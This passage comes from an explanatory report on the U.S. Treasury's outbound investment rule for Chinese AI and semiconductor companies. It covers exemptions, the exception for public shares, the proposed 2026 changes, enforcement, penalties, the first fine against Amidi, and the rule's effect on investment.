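Section 850.502 provides a separate national-interest exemption, which a U.S. person must request. The request must explain how the deal would affect the national interest. Treasury consults other agencies and may consider supply chains, defense production, American technological leadership and the harm from blocking the deal. It can attach binding conditions, and an exemption is valid only if a senior Treasury official signs it. An investment in a Chinese supplier might qualify if the supplier made a part that American defense manufacturers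 could not get elsewhere, but an ordinary venture investment in a chatbot company probably would not.

### Public shares in Chinese AI developers

The rule bars American funds from buying a private stake in Zhipu because it is an AI developer on the Entity List. But Zhipu and its rival MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the exception for public securities covers banned deals as well as reportable ones. An American fund can buy Zhipu shares on the exchange without telling Treasury, as long as it gets no special rights. Other laws still apply, including sanctions that restrict trading in the securities of companies on Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies.

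On December 23, 2025, about two weeks before Zhipu's listing, Treasury issued guidance on buying securities directly from the companies that issue them. The guidance confirmed that the exception covers follow-on offerings, in which a listed company sells more shares, according to Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026). It also addressed convertible bonds and subscriptions to initial public offerings (IPOs), which are harder to classify because investors may commit their money before trading begins. Simpson Thacher says Treasury adopted positions the industry had argued for. Another law firm, Debevoise, concludes in *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) that the guidance broadened the exception.

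Critics of the exception have a strong point about follow-on offerings. When an American buys existing Zhipu shares, the money goes to the previous owner, but when Zhipu sells new shares, it receives the money and can spend it on processors and researchers. Even without special rights, a large, well-known American buyer could also improve the company's standing, one of the intangible benefits that worry Treasury.

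The fund industry defends the exception mainly by arguing that public shareholders rarely bring such benefits. The Investment Company Institute, a trade association for funds, argued that public securities were highly unlikely to carry the risks the program targets (ICI, 2023). In a later letter, it called the exception a key part of a workable program (ICI, 2025). Without it, a fund that tracks a broad stock index might have to investigate the AI work of every Chinese company in the index, and investigate again as those companies changed.

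This defense works well for ordinary trading but less well for new shares. An index fund has little influence over a company and cannot easily avoid owning it, whereas a fund that buys a large block in an offering chooses to finance it. Treasury could cover large purchases of new shares and still exempt trading between investors. That would close much of the gap at a modest cost, although American banks and funds would lose business to foreign competitors.

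### The proposed changes

The 2026 proposal would make it harder for a company to avoid the rule by moving abroad. The Rhodium Group explains that a company's principal place of business would include the location of its main business activities, even if its formal headquarters were elsewhere. A Singapore company with most of its engineers in Beijing could therefore count as Chinese. Rhodium thinks Treasury probably had Manus in mind.

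The proposal would also cover companies under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person, whether through shares, contracts or other means. Part 850 already has a similar test for control by the Chinese government, and the proposal would extend that test to private companies and individuals. A company could then be covered if a Chinese founder held only 30 percent of its shares but had the power to direct its management. Start-ups could no longer fall outside the rule just because their founders' stakes had shrunk, but investors would have to examine shareholder agreements and informal influence, which are harder to check than share registers.

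Some of these changes follow from the COINS Act. The Act's definition includes members of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and entities under their "direction or control", and leaves Treasury to define those words, according to the law firm Sidley (2026). The Act also replaces the test based on revenue and spending, which applied to parents that depend on a Chinese developer, with one based on ownership. The new test covers companies at least half owned by a covered foreign person, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A foreign parent that gets most of its revenue from a Chinese AI unit might therefore no longer be covered on that ground, though it could still be covered on another. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) calls it unclear whether the change will have any material impact.

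Treasury would ban otherwise notifiable deals with companies on either of two additional lists, the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies. The Rhodium Group notes that a listing would also affect deals with a company's affiliates and subsidiaries. American executives at foreign firms would have to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. Neither change would make much difference to investments in AI developers, because the proposal would ban all such investments anyway. Both would matter more for chips, where some deals would remain notifiable.

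Purchases of publicly traded stock would stay exempt, according to Wiseman and Tang. Combined with the flat ban on AI investments, this would widen the difference in treatment between private and public companies. An American could not buy a private stake in a small Chinese maker of translation software, but could still buy shares in Zhipu.

Wiseman and Tang also report that the proposal would apply only to investments of more than $50,000, while other accounts say that floor applies only to reporting. A general floor would let an American put $40,000 into a private Chinese AI start-up, but a floor on reporting alone would not, because the investment would be banned rather than reportable. Part 850 has no general minimum, so a $40,000 stake can already be a covered transaction.

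## How is the rule enforced, and what has it done so far?

Investors judge their own deals without prior approval, so Treasury enforces the rule by examining the reports it receives and looking for deals that investors should have reported or should not have made. By October 2026, it had received about 100 reports and announced one fine.

### The Office of Global Transactions

The Office of Global Transactions runs the program. It was new when Treasury issued the final rule, according to ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Dept Finalizes Outbound Investment Security Program*, and it still had that name in August 2026. It is one of six offices in Treasury's Office of Investment Security, which also does much of CFIUS's work. Its director, David Shogren, previously led monitoring and enforcement for CFIUS.

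The office analyzes investors' reports, monitors markets for unreported or banned deals, and takes enforcement action. CFIUS divides similar work among three offices, according to its *OIS Leadership Structure*. The outbound office can also consult scientists and engineers in the Office of Research and Analysis, who serve both programs. AI cases may well require their help, for example to check an estimate of training compute or to decide whether a start-up has substantively modified somebody else's model.

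The law firm Seward & Kissel's alert *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities* calls the COINS Act's authorization of $150 million a year "staggering" and takes it as a sign that Treasury plans significant enforcement. But the authorization is only a ceiling, and Skadden reported in early 2026 that the actual budget request was less than $10 million, with authority to hire seven people. A small office can run the program because investors do most of the screening themselves, but it probably can't search very widely for unreported deals.

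### How an investor reports a deal

The U.S. person who makes a notifiable investment, or controls the foreign entity that makes it, must file a report through a website called the Outbound Notification System. The report describes the investor, the deal, the target and the technology. An investor buying a stake in a Chinese maker of warehouse robots, for example, would have to describe the software that controls the robots and the terms of the purchase. The investor must also certify that the report is complete and accurate, and keep a copy with the supporting documents.

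The deadline is always 30 calendar days, normally counted from the day the deal closes. An investor may file earlier, but must then update the report within 30 days of closing if the facts have materially changed. An investor who finds a significant error in a report, or obtains information that was unavailable at filing, has 30 days to tell Treasury.

An investor who learns only after closing that the rule covered a deal has 30 days from that discovery to report it. Suppose a fund buys shares in a Chinese start-up in June and learns on September 10 that the start-up's model had already passed the reporting threshold for training compute. The fund must report the deal by October 10. It must also explain what checks it made before investing and why they failed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Outbound Investment Rule Embraces New National Security Paradigm*.

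Treasury may ask follow-up questions, which the investor must answer. It may also not respond at all, according to a note in the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Silence does not mean that Treasury has approved the deal, and officials could still conclude later that it was banned.

Treasury had started using these powers by May 2025, less than five months after the rule took effect (Torres Trade Law, *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors*, 2025). Officials approached venture capital and private equity firms about deals that the rule might cover and asked questions about reports already filed, according to Big Law Reporter's *Treasury enforces outbound investment security program amid ongoing review*. The Trump administration was still considering whether to change or rescind the program, so waiting for the outcome was risky for investors.

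### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A fund that makes a banned investment of $10 million could therefore owe up to $20 million.

In January 2025, Treasury raised the fixed amount from $368,136 to account for inflation, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). It would normally have risen again in 2026, but a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing the necessary price data for October 2025. The White House budget office therefore canceled the 2026 increases, and agencies still use the 2025 amounts, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

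Willful violations are crimes. A court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and send an individual to prison for up to 20 years. Treasury cannot prosecute these cases itself but can refer them to the Justice Department.

Treasury can also cancel a prohibited transaction or force the investor to sell the stake. It cannot do either for a notifiable transaction that the investor failed to report. In that case, the investor may have to pay a fine but can keep the shares.

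Most of the duties fall on U.S. persons, but the provision against evasion applies to anyone. A foreign parent company that routes a banned deal around its American subsidiary could therefore be liable.

### Credit for coming forward

Investors who report their own violations may receive a smaller penalty or none. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) says officials will consider how soon the investor came forward and whether Treasury already knew about the violation. An investor who needs time to investigate can send a short disclosure first and the details later.

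A disclosure generally earns no credit if another party has already told the government, if a regulator prompted it, or if it is misleading or materially incomplete. A company also gets no credit when an employee goes to Treasury without senior management's authorization. Managers therefore have a reason to disclose a problem quickly once they discover it, because a colleague or business partner could report it first through Treasury's tip line.

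Treasury also weighs the harm to national security, whether the violation was negligent or deliberate, how senior the people involved were, and whether the investor tried to hide it. Cooperation and a good compliance program count in the investor's favor. Treasury expects to explain the violation and let the investor respond before it imposes a penalty. But the guidance has no formula for calculating a penalty from these factors, so an investor deciding whether to come forward cannot calculate how much doing so would reduce the penalty.

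### The first fine: Amidi and Noematrix

Treasury imposed its first penalty under the rule in July 2026, when it fined the American company Amidi, LLC $200,000. It announced the fine on October 7 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Amidi is the parent of the organization that does business as Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley investor that runs programs for start-ups.

On April 19, 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi invested about $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, a private company known as Noematrix. Noematrix develops "embodied" AI, models and software that let robots understand their surroundings and carry out physical tasks. The technology can be used in logistics, household services and food processing. The rule most likely covered the deal under its criterion for AI that controls robots.

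Because Amidi controlled the Chinese fund, Section 850.402 required Amidi to report the deal. If the deal closed on the day of the investment, the filing was due by May 19, 2025. Amidi did not file, and Treasury found the deal through its "regular and ongoing compliance and market monitoring efforts", according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

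The fine was for failing to report the investment. *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* (方, 2026) points out that Treasury did not accuse Noematrix of wrongdoing or say that the investment was banned. The article, which draws on the South China Morning Post, adds that Treasury did not explain how it arrived at $200,000. The maximum was the higher of $377,700 and twice the investment, which was $184,956, so the fine was about 53 percent of the $377,700 limit.

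Without an explanation, other investors can't tell which factors raised or lowered the fine. Treasury may have wanted to show that it would pursue even a small deal made through a foreign fund. The case shows that Treasury can find such a deal without a report from the investor, but the penalty came more than a year after the missed deadline.

Treasury's 2026 proposal would flatly ban the same investment, because Noematrix develops AI and the investment was above the proposed $50,000 floor. Instead of reporting the deal, Amidi would probably have had to take all reasonable steps to stop its fund from making it.

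### About 100 reports in 21 months

The Treasury Department says it received about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months of the program, or about five a month. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. The total combines AI and semiconductor deals but includes no ordinary quantum deals, because the rule bans covered investments in that sector outright.

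The number of reports is a poor measure of how much Americans invest. It excludes purchases of public shares, other exempt deals, and investments in AI companies whose systems meet none of the criteria. A single funding round may also produce two reports if two American funds join it and each has to file. The number also omits deals that investors should have reported but didn't, so one fine against 100 reports does not mean that compliance is high.

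Officials can still use the reports for enforcement, by comparing them with public announcements of funding rounds to find investors who have not filed.

### American investment in Chinese AI before and after the rule

Americans were important backers of Chinese AI before the rule. *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals from 2015 to 2021, about 17 percent of all investment deals in Chinese AI companies. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the money the companies raised in that period. The total includes money from investors in other countries, so the American contribution was smaller, but the study could not determine by how much.

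U.S. venture investment in China then fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to figures from the data company PitchBook that Reuters published in August 2023. These figures cover all sectors and are not directly comparable with CSET's. But they show that the fall began well before President Biden signed his order in August 2023, and more than two years before investors had to comply with Part 850.

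Other causes can explain much of the decline. Beijing had cracked down on its own technology companies, China's economy was slowing, and Chinese start-ups had more trouble listing their shares in New York, which made it harder for their backers to cash out. In June 2023 Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known American venture firms, announced that it would separate from its Chinese business.

Some of the decline may still be due to investors anticipating the restrictions. Congress had been debating outbound controls since 2018, and a venture fund that expects to hold a stake for ten years has good reason to avoid a sector that the government may soon restrict. A simple comparison of investment before and after January 2025 would miss this early effect and would attribute to the rule any continuing decline that had other causes.

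The number of notifications does not show whether the rule has changed American investment in Chinese AI. CSET's 401 deals and the 100 notifications filed in 21 months both average about 57 a year, but the two counts are not comparable, because the notifications include chip deals and leave out many AI deals that CSET would have counted. A fair test would track only American investment in private Chinese AI companies and compare it with investment from countries that have no such rule.

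### Does the rule deter investors?

Supporters argue that the rule discourages investors from risky deals even when Treasury takes no action. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies described the 2026 proposal to Wiseman and Tang as a warning to markets that the government is watching where American money goes and which technologies it helps develop. The Amidi fine makes that warning more credible. Funds don't have to disclose deals they drop because of the rule, so the effect could be larger than the public record suggests. But the rule did not deter Benchmark from investing in Manus in 2025, when it was already in force and Manus's Chinese roots were publicly known.

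The cost of compliance is easier to see. Besides those who filed reports, many investors and their lawyers have consulted Treasury, and every fund that considers a Chinese technology company has to check the company's owners and products. Jason Chipman, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal would require "more substantial compliance programs". These checks can cost nearly as much for a $100,000 investment as for a $10 million one, so they probably discourage small investors most, including some whose deals the rule allows.

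Skadden predicted in early 2026 that the COINS Act would have no major effect on American investment abroad, because it expected Treasury to stay close to the existing regulations. The proposed flat ban on AI investments undermines that assumption, though the ban will have little effect if few Americans still invest in private Chinese AI companies.

Critics also argue that other investors will replace the Americans. CSET's figures give this some support, because about 83 percent of the deals from 2015 to 2021 had no American investor. The Financial Times reported that in 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer.

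But the deals with American investors were much larger, averaging about $100 million, compared with about $37 million for the rest. That may be because Americans picked the most promising companies, or because their reputation attracted other investors. If reputation was the main reason, a company that replaced the American share of a round would not recover everything it had lost. Treasury's argument about intangible benefits depends on the second explanation, but the totals cannot show which one is right.
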